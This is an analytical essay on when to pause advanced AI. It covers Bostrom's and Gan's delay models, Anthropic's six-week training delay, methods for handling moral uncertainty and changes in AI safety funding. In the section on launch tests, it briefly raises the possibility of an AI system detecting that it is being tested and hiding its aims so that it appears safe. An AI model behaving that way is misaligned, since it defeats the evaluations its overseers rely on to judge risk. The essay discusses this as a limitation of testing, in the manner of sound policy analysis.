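| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is modest, typically less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. The waits are longest in that case, provided the research is still useful. At a starting risk of 1%, it is best to launch at once unless research removes nearly all of the risk within a year.

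That conclusion depends heavily on the hazard of 2.5% a year. With a starting risk of 20% and a tenth of the risk removed each year, the best wait is eight months. If the hazard were 1%, which is still above the current death rate, the best wait would be more than eight years. A person who shares Bostrom's moral assumptions can therefore support a much longer pause than his table suggests.

Bostrom's later models add discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and diminishing returns on extra years. In one version with all three, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, people launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%, whether it started at 50% or 99%. If research removes half of the risk each year, they launch when it has fallen to about 4%.

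### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may go much faster once researchers have the system they are trying to make safe. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. During Phase 2, researchers can study the system, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work.

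He assumes that progress in Phase 2 starts quickly and then slows. Research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 0.3 years of Phase 2 therefore lower the risk by 30%, more than the 23% from five years of Phase 1 at 5% a year.

Suppose Phase 1 lasts five years and research removes 5% of the risk each year. The best pause in Phase 2 is then about nine months if the initial risk was 20%, and 2.2 years if it was 80%. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's eight scenarios last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years because he assumes progress slows at those points. The exact lengths are therefore weak evidence of how long a real pause should last.

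Bostrom also considers what people should do if they can shorten Phase 1. Suppose Phase 1 would normally last ten years, with 5% progress a year, and the risk starts at 20%. The best plan in his model is to skip Phase 1 entirely and pause for 1.3 years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

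Under the fast plan, developers launch at a risk of about 10.5%. If they instead complete Phase 1 and then pause for 3.6 months, the risk falls to 8.3%, but the launch comes nine years later. At the 2025 death rate, about 570 million people would die in those nine years, while the lower risk would save about 180 million existing people in expectation. The fast plan is therefore better for living people, even without assuming Bostrom's high mortality hazard. A survival-first longtermist should prefer the slower plan, as long as other existential risks add less than about two percentage points over the nine years.

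The fast plan also relies on developers pausing when they reach AGI. If they hurry through Phase 1 and competition then makes them launch immediately, the risk is 20% instead of 10.5%. People who doubt that a late pause is possible have much less reason to support going fast now.

The pause itself might also be dangerous. Systems close to AGI could help people make bioweapons, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to cause a war. In the scenario with no Phase 1 and a starting risk of 20%, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

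### Letting tests decide

Nobody will know exactly how dangerous a new system is, so Bostrom models a decision-maker who thinks its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work lowers the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, and the decision-maker then chooses whether to launch or continue the safety work.

Testing lets the launch date depend on evidence instead of being fixed in advance. In one scenario, the average wait is about five months for a system in the safest category and 5.6 years for one in the most dangerous. Testing there raises the overall average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

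Testing can also lead to an earlier launch. In another scenario, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Living people still benefit in Bostrom's model because safe systems reach them sooner. A longtermist would demand much stronger evidence of safety from the same tests before launching.

Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on a bad result. Tests would also be less useful for a system that detected it was being tested and hid its aims, which could make the most dangerous systems look safe.

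### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Poor regulation could create paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

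Under an international agreement, some countries might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating, and enforcing the agreement could lead to a more totalitarian world. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting, each new group might postpone the launch again.

Other items on the list concern the campaign itself. If campaigners predict a catastrophe that doesn't happen, people may ignore later warnings. Some activists could become violent, and AI companies might respond to political pressure by playing down the risks. Bostrom accepts that a failed campaign could also do some good, such as increasing funding for safety research.

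He doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects are, but we can calculate how likely they would have to be to make a pause a mistake. Suppose a two-year pause would lower the risk from 20% to 16.2% if it went well and raise it to 25% if it backfired. A longtermist should oppose the pause only if the chance of backfiring is above about 43%. For someone who counts only living people, the threshold is about 29%, because about 126 million people would die during the two years.

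The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most positive about a pause by the leading developer, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to lead to bureaucracy and militarisation. A worldwide ban could stop development from moving elsewhere, but it is also the most likely to become permanent.

Bostrom thinks that any developer's current lead is only a few months, so waiting ten or twenty years would require international agreement. He suggests a more limited option, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

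### Promising both low risk and a short delay

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows how well safety research works. Gan asks under what conditions a regulator who doesn't know this can still promise the monthly risk ceiling and one-year deadline described earlier. Gan's model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control.

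These inputs are judgments from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. Gan also uses the group's view that a system of independent safety assessments could lower the 75% to about 40%, and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be.

The company cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as this. If it is at least 69% as productive, the company can keep both, for example by using all its computing power for safety research in the first year and then developing AI along the original path, a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can use the rest for more safety research.

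At 69% productivity, the plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would go 30 months without AI services and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, another plan keeps both promises after seven and a half months of concentrated safety research. It also leaves a risk of about 8%, but customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

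If these figures are right, a year's delay would help living people far more than it would harm them. At most 0.77% of them would die because of it, and the probability of a takeover would fall by 67 percentage points. Even if a takeover killed only half of humanity, the delay would save about 2.7 billion people in expectation. It would also be worthwhile if the risk at full speed were only 5% and fell in the same proportion. How quickly safety research reduces the risk therefore matters more here than the starting risk. In Gan's main scenario, ordinary safety work removes about 64% of the remaining danger in a year, compared with 10% in many of Bostrom's examples.

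Slowing down can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from each advance to a stronger system, and some from each month that a dangerous system is in use. A slower pace adds to the second kind of danger without changing the first. If safety research had no effect, a rule reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring companies to do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

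Gan's results also favour an earlier pause than Bostrom's do. A one-year pause at the beginning of the 18 months, with extra safety research, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. By month 16, another month of waiting with ordinary safety spending adds more danger than it removes. Starting the pause around month nine is best only if research productivity triples as AI improves and half of the early safety knowledge becomes useless. Even then, the later start lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

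The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gan's model begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so both results are compatible with waiting until AI is very capable before pausing. They differ on whether to pause before the most dangerous system exists. The answer depends on how much more researchers could learn from that system and how dangerous it would be to keep it.

Gan also examines the worry that computing power would build up during a pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards. In the model, even a one-year pause with no safety learning lowers the risk by 4.7 points if it comes at the start, because the company later spends less time with each dangerous system. This result assumes that a sudden rise in capability is no more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size, which people who worry about sudden jumps usually reject.

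### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January is a real example for these calculations. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay. According to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

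At 170,000 deaths a day, postponing the benefits of AI by six weeks would lead to at most 7.1 million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.09 percentage points.

However, a six-week delay to one company's training run could delay superintelligence by less than six weeks, because other companies would continue to work and Anthropic could keep using its existing models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, estimates a delay of only two to three days. On that estimate, the delay would lead to about 425,000 deaths at most, and reducing risk by 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000, would be enough to break even.

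Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days, and a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The table compares these delays with the year or two that he hopes to gain.

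| Delay to superintelligence | Extra deaths, at most | Break-even for living people | Break-even for a billion-year future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 days (the training delay, as estimated) | 0.4 million | 0.005 points | 1 in 150 billion |
| 37 days (a 14-day wait for each model) | 6.3 million | 0.08 points | 1 in 10 billion |
| Six weeks (the training delay at its longest) | 7.1 million | 0.09 points | About 1 in 10 billion |
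| 126 days (a 60-day wait for each model) | 21 million | 0.26 points | 1 in 3 billion |
| Two years | 124 million | 1.5 points | 1 in 500 million |

If only people alive today count, whether a full six-week delay is worthwhile depends most on the current risk and the rate of safety progress. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, six weeks lowers it by about 0.24 percentage points, which easily justifies the delay. If the risk is 5%, the same rate of progress lowers it by only 0.06 points, and the delay isn't worthwhile. If the actual delay is two or three days, moving 100 people to safety work may matter more than the extra time. That transfer would only need to lower the risk by one in 20,000, but nobody has measured its effect.

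Amodei has personal reasons to take the loss from delay seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet the size of that loss makes almost no difference to a survival-first longtermist, who would accept six weeks of delay to reduce risk by about one in ten billion. This longtermist cares about whether the delay makes a catastrophe more or less likely overall, so a small effect on competition could matter far more than the lost time. Suppose the delay raised by one in 10,000 the chance that a less careful rival would launch first, and the rival's system was ten percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would add a risk of one in 100,000, which is roughly 100,000 times the reduction that would justify the delay.

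Longtermists who think the risk is high may still find the delay far too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Häggström (2026) is just as critical of the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who need to stop the car, not just slow down.

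A trajectory-focused longtermist mainly asks who would gain influence during a pause. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. A six-week pause is unlikely to change which country leads, but one lasting several years might.

Someone focused on suffering would look first at how Anthropic uses the pause. Better security could keep the model away from malevolent people, and alignment work could help prevent malicious traits. If the work made the model more obedient without addressing those dangers, the pause would do little to prevent the outcomes this person fears most.

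## Which AI priorities hold up under moral uncertainty

Many people find more than one of these moral positions plausible, and governments and companies will have to make decisions about AI long before philosophers agree. Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should be uncertain about population axiology, because every theory has some implication that is hard to accept.

One response is to act on the theory that seems most likely to be true, but the choice then depends on how you divide views into theories. Suppose someone has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.6 in the view that only existing people count and 0.4 in longtermism. They would act on the first view. But if they split it into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, they would act on longtermism instead, even though they are no more confident in it than before. This approach also leaves out how much is at stake on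 each theory.

### An invented choice between three launch plans

In a hypothetical example, this person can launch superintelligence now, pause briefly once AGI exists, or pause for fifty years. The brief pause resembles Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then slow down. The scores are invented and only show how the methods work.

| | Launch now | Brief pause | Fifty-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
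| Existing-people view (credence 0.6) | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Longtermist view (credence 0.4) | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Expected value on equal scales | 4.8 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Expected value if longtermist stakes are 1,000 times larger | 4.8 | 2,806 | 4,000 |

The most popular method among philosophers is to maximise expected moral value. You multiply each theory's score for an option by your credence in the theory, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. The method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a version of it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

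On equal scales, the brief pause is easily the best option. The fifty-year pause becomes the best option if the longtermist stakes are just over five times larger. If they are a thousand times larger, it is the best option even if the person's credence in longtermism is only 0.4%. Launching now is never the best option, because the brief pause is better on both views.

### Why the total view tends to dominate

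The stakes on the total view can easily be a thousand times larger than the stakes for living people, because they grow with the number of possible future people. A sacrifice by the present generation is equally bad for living people whether it protects a billion future lives or a trillion. Greaves and Ord show that, against most of the main rival theories, any nonzero credence in the total view is enough for it to eventually determine which option has the highest expected moral value as the future population grows.

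In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century. Everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Together they would give up as much welfare as 7 million lives contain and save 700 million future lives in expectation. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. Someone should therefore make the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

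Delaying AI can produce an even larger ratio. Suppose a one-year pause would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. By a simple count of lives, it would save about 8 million living people in expectation but lose up to 63 million, a net loss of up to 55 million. If humanity's future would otherwise be as long as in Greaves and Ord's example, the pause would also protect 70 billion future lives in expectation, more than a thousand times the net loss.

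These ratios depend on forecasts as well as moral theory. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, as in one of Thorstad's models, humanity could expect only four more centuries and 28 billion more people. The sacrifice Greaves and Ord describe would then lose 7 million lives to protect 280,000, so it would be a mistake even on the total view.

Strictly speaking, a blend of the total view and critical-level views dominates. A credence of 0.4 in the total view and 0.1 in a critical level of 3 has the same effect as a credence of 0.5 in a critical level of 0.6. Future lives with welfare above 0.6 then count in favour of survival. But someone who expected mediocre future lives and had a lot of credence in high critical levels would reach the opposite conclusion, because the badness of a large population would dominate.

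### Comparing stakes across theories

Calculating expected moral value across moral theories requires a common scale, which the theories themselves don't provide. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people at an average welfare of 50 with a population of 16 at an average of 25. The smaller population is better by 25 points on the average view, and the larger one is better by 200 points on the total view. With equal credence in both views, the larger population has the higher expected value. But if you multiplied all the average view's values by a million, that view would still rank populations the same way, and the smaller population would have the higher expected value.

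Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are meaningless. Greaves and Ord disagree, and point out that some theories have enough in common to suggest a natural scale. For example, the total view and the existing-people view can agree on how good it is to give a living person another year of health, and differ only on whether future people count. Greaves and Ord's 99-to-1 ratio relies on this assumption.

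A natural scale is harder to find for views that give extra weight to suffering, which Greaves and Ord don't include in their comparison. In the earlier example, 99% of lives have a welfare of 5 and 1% have −5. The average life in that future adds 4.9 to the value of the world on the total view, but subtracts about 45 on a view that counts misery 1,000 times as much as happiness. Neither view determines how its values should be compared with the other's. If the two agree on the value of happiness, anyone with more than about 10% credence in the suffering-focused view should consider this future bad in expectation. If they instead agree on the badness of misery, so that happiness is worth a thousandth as much on the suffering-focused view, the required credence rises to 99%.

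Another method is to normalise the stakes first, so that each theory starts with equal influence. The simplest version sets every theory's best option to 1 and its worst to 0. In the invented example, this cancels the factor of a thousand, and the brief pause wins again. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising the variance instead, a measure of how widely a theory's scores are spread. The brief pause still wins, because the two views' scores are about equally spread out on the 0-to-1 scale.

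Normalising has a strange side effect: adding a terrible option can change the winner. Suppose someone proposes cutting everyone's medical care to pay for underground refuges, which scores −90 on the existing-people view and 5 on the longtermist view. The −90 widens the range of scores on the existing-people view, so the fifty-year pause's disadvantage on that view shrinks when both views are rescaled from 0 to 1. The fifty-year pause then beats the brief pause by 0.94 to 0.88, although nobody would choose the refuges. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that a possible solution is to ignore options that are worse than some alternative on every view. With the refuges excluded, the brief pause wins again.

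Normalising makes it much harder for the total view to dominate, and Greaves and Ord leave open whether it would still dominate with realistic population sizes. But normalising also prevents a theory from counting for more when it implies that far more is at stake. Someone who thinks longtermism might be true because so many lives depend on our choices may find that hard to accept.

### Small credences and enormous stakes

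Fanaticism can arise from uncertainty about moral theories as well as from uncertain forecasts. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor who is almost certain that they should pay for malaria nets, but who has a tiny credence in a religion according to which saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. If the donor maximises expected moral value, they may have to fund missionaries instead.

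Greaves and Ord accept that the method seems to go wrong in such cases, but they compare their extinction example to insuring a house, which is sensible even if the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%. They think nobody familiar with the arguments should have a credence much below 1% in the total and critical-level views, so giving these views a lot of influence is not like following a theory that almost everyone rejects.

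This is a good defence of taking the total view seriously, but multiplying small probabilities can still produce a far smaller one. Suppose someone has 10% credence in the total view, sees a 1% chance of a very long future, and is considering a project that would lower extinction risk by 1 in 100,000. Multiplying these gives a one in 100 million chance that the total view is correct, the future is very long, and the project prevents extinction.

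### A moral parliament

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person could imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their delegates negotiate as if a lottery would pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a small minority has something to bargain with. The option with the most votes actually wins.

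In the invented example, 60 delegates represent existing people and 40 represent longtermism. If they can't agree, a lottery gives the brief pause a 60% chance and the fifty-year pause a 40% chance. The longtermist delegates expect 8.2 points from the lottery and 7 from agreeing to a brief pause, so they vote for fifty years and lose by 60 to 40.

Both sides could do better if the parliament also had to decide who controls a research budget. Suppose control is worth 1 point on the existing-people view and 5 on the longtermist view. Without a deal, the existing-people side expects 6.6 points and the longtermist side expects 10.2. If the longtermists accept a brief pause in return for control of the budget, the two sides get 10 and 12.

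Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a similar method, in which an imaginary representative of each theory owns a share of your resources and accepts only deals that are better than spending that share alone. The representatives choose the deal with the highest product of their gains. This protects bargaining methods from fanaticism, because if longtermist stakes become a thousand times larger, so does the product for every deal, and the choice stays the same.

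The weakness of these methods is that the rules of an imaginary negotiation are partly arbitrary. If failing to agree led to each side's worst outcome instead of a lottery, the longtermists would accept a brief pause. The result can also depend on which decisions the delegates discuss together, as in the research budget example. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person should consider whatever plans they can decide on now. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less convinced, and tentatively prefer at least one version of maximising expected value.

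### How funders and researchers use these methods

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, divides its money between several worldviews, each a combination of moral assumptions and beliefs about how to do good. Its co-founder Karnofsky set out this policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, also titled *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Work on AI safety fits most naturally under catastrophic risks.

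Coefficient Giving doubts that these worldviews share a common scale, so it generally divides its money among them according to how credible each one seems. It accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. Under this policy, learning that the future could contain a thousand times as many people would not multiply the AI safety budget by a thousand. Diversifying can also make sense on a single scale, because the best projects in each area eventually run out. That matters less to small donors, who Coefficient Giving thinks can sensibly focus on one area.

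The approach is better suited to budgets than to launch dates. A donor can give 60% of their money to one cause and 40% to another, but the launch of a superintelligence can't be divided this way. Splitting money can also be wasteful when two moral views imply opposite goals. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor whose gifts to a fertility programme and a contraception programme cancel out, even though funding malaria nets would have been better according to both of her moral views. Someone who funded campaigns both for and against a long pause could make the same mistake, since spending all the money on safety research might be better according to both views.

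Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users choose worldviews, assign delegates to each, and see how different methods would divide money among 19 hypothetical projects. Rethink Priorities also used it to model the effective altruism movement, based on a 2019 survey. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians. The delegates considered nine projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk, including one on AI.

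Maximising expected value sent the money to AI and farmed shrimp welfare. Acting on the most popular worldview strongly favoured projects to reduce catastrophic risks, while ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp. Approval voting, in which delegates support every option they find acceptable, spread the money more widely, and the two bargaining methods spread it further still. The same moral views could therefore justify spending a large share on AI or a much smaller one, depending on how they were combined.

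The results also depended heavily on factual assumptions. The Cassandra Fund, a project that would campaign for laws against existential threats, did poorly under the default settings. When Rethink Priorities made the fund's potential benefits ten times larger, it won under both expected value and bargaining, but not under approval voting. The team had chosen the default benefits partly to produce plausible rankings, so the tool is better for exploring disagreements than for showing that AI projects deserve funding. The tool also treats AI work as a single project, so it can't compare a pause with safety research.

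### Safety research and launch tests

Because the choice of method matters so much, the safest priorities do substantial good on several views and serious harm on none, even if they don't rank first on any view. Whether they are worth supporting then depends little on the credences or the scale.

Safety research that doesn't delay the launch of AI comes closest to meeting this test. It gives people alive today a better chance of surviving the launch, and none of them die waiting for it. Survival-first longtermists see a much larger benefit because they also count every later generation. Trajectory-focused longtermists may be nearly indifferent to research that only makes AI more obedient to its owner. Someone like Barnett, who thinks AI successors might be as good as humans, may see no long-run benefit but still has a reason to protect people alive today.

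The most likely objection comes from people focused on suffering, who worry that an almost aligned AI could be worse than one that is indifferent to human values. Their concern deserves attention even from people who think it is unlikely to be right, because a larger future could also contain more suffering. Spending part of the budget on preventing the worst failures would address much of this objection while taking little away from the priorities of other views.

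Tests that inform launch decisions also have wide support, because they help people alive today avoid both a reckless launch and a needless delay. Someone already sure that the risk is negligible will see little point in them. For people focused on reducing suffering, the tests help only if they check for malicious traits as well as loss of control.

Agreeing to run tests is easier than agreeing on what counts as passing. If tests put a system's risk at 3%, someone who counts only living people might launch it, while a survival-first longtermist might want to wait until the risk was below 1%. A longtermist might even oppose a testing scheme if other people set the pass mark, because reassuring results could lead to an earlier launch.

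### The ability to pause

People can support the ability to pause without agreeing on when to use it. That ability might consist of an international agreement, inspectors who can check data centres, and companies that are prepared to stop. A credible way to pause late makes compromise possible. Without it, the brief pause in the invented example is impossible, and the two views directly conflict. Launching now beats a permanent commitment to wait fifty years by 4.8 to 4.0 on equal scales, but loses if longtermist stakes are more than 20% larger.

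Survival-first longtermists gain the most from the ability to pause AI, because they would pause over a smaller remaining risk than others would. Living people gain if the pause is short and safety research moves quickly. Old and sick people have more reason to object, since a government that can stop AI for six months might stop it for twenty years. People who expect safety research to achieve nothing may not care whether the ability exists but oppose using it.

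Trajectory-focused longtermists might object instead that an authority able to stop AI development everywhere would be very powerful. A pause could be set to expire unless governments renewed it, as *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests for major treaties. That would reassure people who fear a permanent ban, but survival-first longtermists might worry that the pause would expire before the system was safe.

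### Checks on power and irreversible commitments

Checks on concentrated power matter most to trajectory-focused longtermists and to people who fear a cruel ruler with advanced AI. These checks also protect people alive today from repression. A survival-first longtermist who expects rule by a small group to preserve most of the future's value may be nearly indifferent to them, and might object if they broke up a careful project or spread dangerous abilities.

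The narrower checks are therefore more robust. Audits for secret loyalties, for example, don't give anyone else a dangerous model. The case for breaking up an AI company depends much more on which catastrophe is worse.

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right has a special reason to avoid irreversible commitments, because they may learn more later. Trajectory-focused longtermists gain the most from this. Survival-first longtermists also want to keep options open, but they might support some permanent rules, such as a ban on engineering deadly pathogens. People focused on suffering could want permanent protection for digital minds, since a temporary law might lapse just as those minds became numerous.

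People alive today have the strongest objection to avoiding irreversible commitments when it means postponing the launch of advanced AI, because some of them would die waiting, and death is irreversible too. Avoiding such commitments works best where delay does little harm, as with claims to resources in space. Postponing those claims for a century would lose at most a ten-millionth of a billion-year future and would barely affect how soon anyone gets better medicine.

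## The move from future generations to living people in AI safety advocacy and funding

The best-known books advocating AI safety between 2014 and 2022 argued mainly from the importance of humanity's long-term future. From about 2022, many advocates began instead with the argument that AI could soon kill people who are alive now. Several funders then dropped the word "longtermism" from their programmes but kept paying for much of the same work.

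### The longtermist books

Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* (2014) by arguing that humanity's principal moral priority, at least "from an impersonal and secular perspective", was to reduce existential risk and make good use of our "cosmic endowment", the resources of space that humanity could one day reach. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He also gave reasons for concern that don't depend on the distant future, including the deaths of people alive when a catastrophe happens.

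In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill defended longtermism but not strong longtermism, partly because he was less sure of the strong version and partly because he thought the two would support the same actions in most cases.

Funders used similar language. The effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, had a Long-Term Future Fund from 2017. In mid-2021, Open Philanthropy split its leadership between two chief executives, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, with AI risk on Karnofsky's side. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger led most of the work meant to have verifiable effects within our lifetimes, while he himself focused increasingly on the very long-run future.

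### The argument from short timelines

In February 2022, Nanda (2022), an AI safety researcher who had just joined Anthropic, argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* that most of this philosophy was unnecessary. He thought effective altruism's main priorities were justified if AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and biological threats had at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%.

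Nanda reasoned that every extra premise gives a listener another chance to disagree. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, cared more about living people than about distant generations, and did not really consider himself a longtermist. He thought these disagreements with other effective altruists had basically no important implications for what he did.

Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those dates, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". People could care about that without first deciding how much they owed to their descendants in the year 30,000. The political newsletter Slow Boring took the same position in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

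Alexander accepted that the two views can conflict in principle. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only living people is indifferent. A longtermist would much rather prevent the war, because the war would also keep all later generations from existing.

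He doubted that real donors often face such choices. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which effective health charities could save for about $30 million. He expected $30 million of work on existential risk to achieve much more than that. At the same rate, a billion dollars would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 30,000 to do as much good for living people as those charities.

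This argument is about spending, and it is much less reliable for decisions about delay. A year's delay has to lower the risk millions of times more to benefit living people than to seem worthwhile to someone who expects a billion-year future. So two people who agree on a safety budget can still disagree about almost any proposal for a pause.

### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied to Alexander that advocates should promote their goals and not just the means they currently favour. People who eat less meat for their health, for example, may replace beef with chicken, which usually means more animals suffer. He feared something similar could happen if advocates presented AI only as a threat to the listener's life.

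Some people might hear how important AI was, decide that the risk was small compared with the prospect of "a digital immortality of bliss", and become accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Others might ignore the danger that aligned AI would lock in bad values, which MacAskill thought could eliminate a large share of the future's expected value. And if AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might drift away, and the advocates who had warned them would lose credibility.

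He also doubted that the new argument was more popular. Rethink Priorities had tested messages on the educated public and found similar reactions to longtermism and existential risk. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When people rated how much governments should prepare for about ten dangers, they ranked AI last.

These tests are poor evidence about the current debate. They did not include a message about AI killing people soon, and Rethink Priorities ran them before ChatGPT made AI a common topic. A reader pointed out to MacAskill that anyone who works on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so persuading them of longtermism first adds a step.

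### New names for old programmes

In 2023, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", and also renamed a grant-making team that had "Longtermism" in its title. It explained that AI and biological risks were not only long-term issues, because both could threaten many people's lives in the near future. This explanation is the clearest statement by a major funder that it had changed its language for the reason Nanda and Alexander gave.

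Other organisations made similar changes. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, replaced its cause area "creating a better future" with "reducing global catastrophic risks". The Longtermism Fund, managed by the advisory group Longview Philanthropy, became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Its purpose hardly changed, since Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page still described it as supporting work to safeguard humanity's long-term future. Longview later closed the fund to focus on advising major donors.

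Open Philanthropy's next changes had little to do with future generations. In October 2025, it renamed its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme "Navigating Transformative AI". According to its *AI Program Update* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), some people had mistaken the programme's focus on risk for general opposition to AI or technology. The programme kept its priorities and its way of choosing grants, but the organisation said it might also fund work on AI's greatest benefits. A month later, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, mainly to show that it wanted to advise many more donors.

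A longtermist organisation can become much more concerned with the next five years without giving up longtermism, as the career advice group 80,000 Hours did. In March 2025, it announced that it would concentrate on helping the world prepare for AGI, which it thought companies might plausibly build by 2030. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now planned to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours denied that its values had changed and said it still aimed to do the most good "over the long term".

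In 2026, EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. Before it closed, the old fund made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million. For now, the new fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where AI is involved. But it can also make a small number of grants for digital sentience and "flourishing futures", which are typical longtermist concerns, so its narrower focus on AI does not limit it to helping people alive today.

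### What happened to the money

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in 2026, gives the amounts it committed in two areas.

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

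Funding for technical AI safety research alone grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

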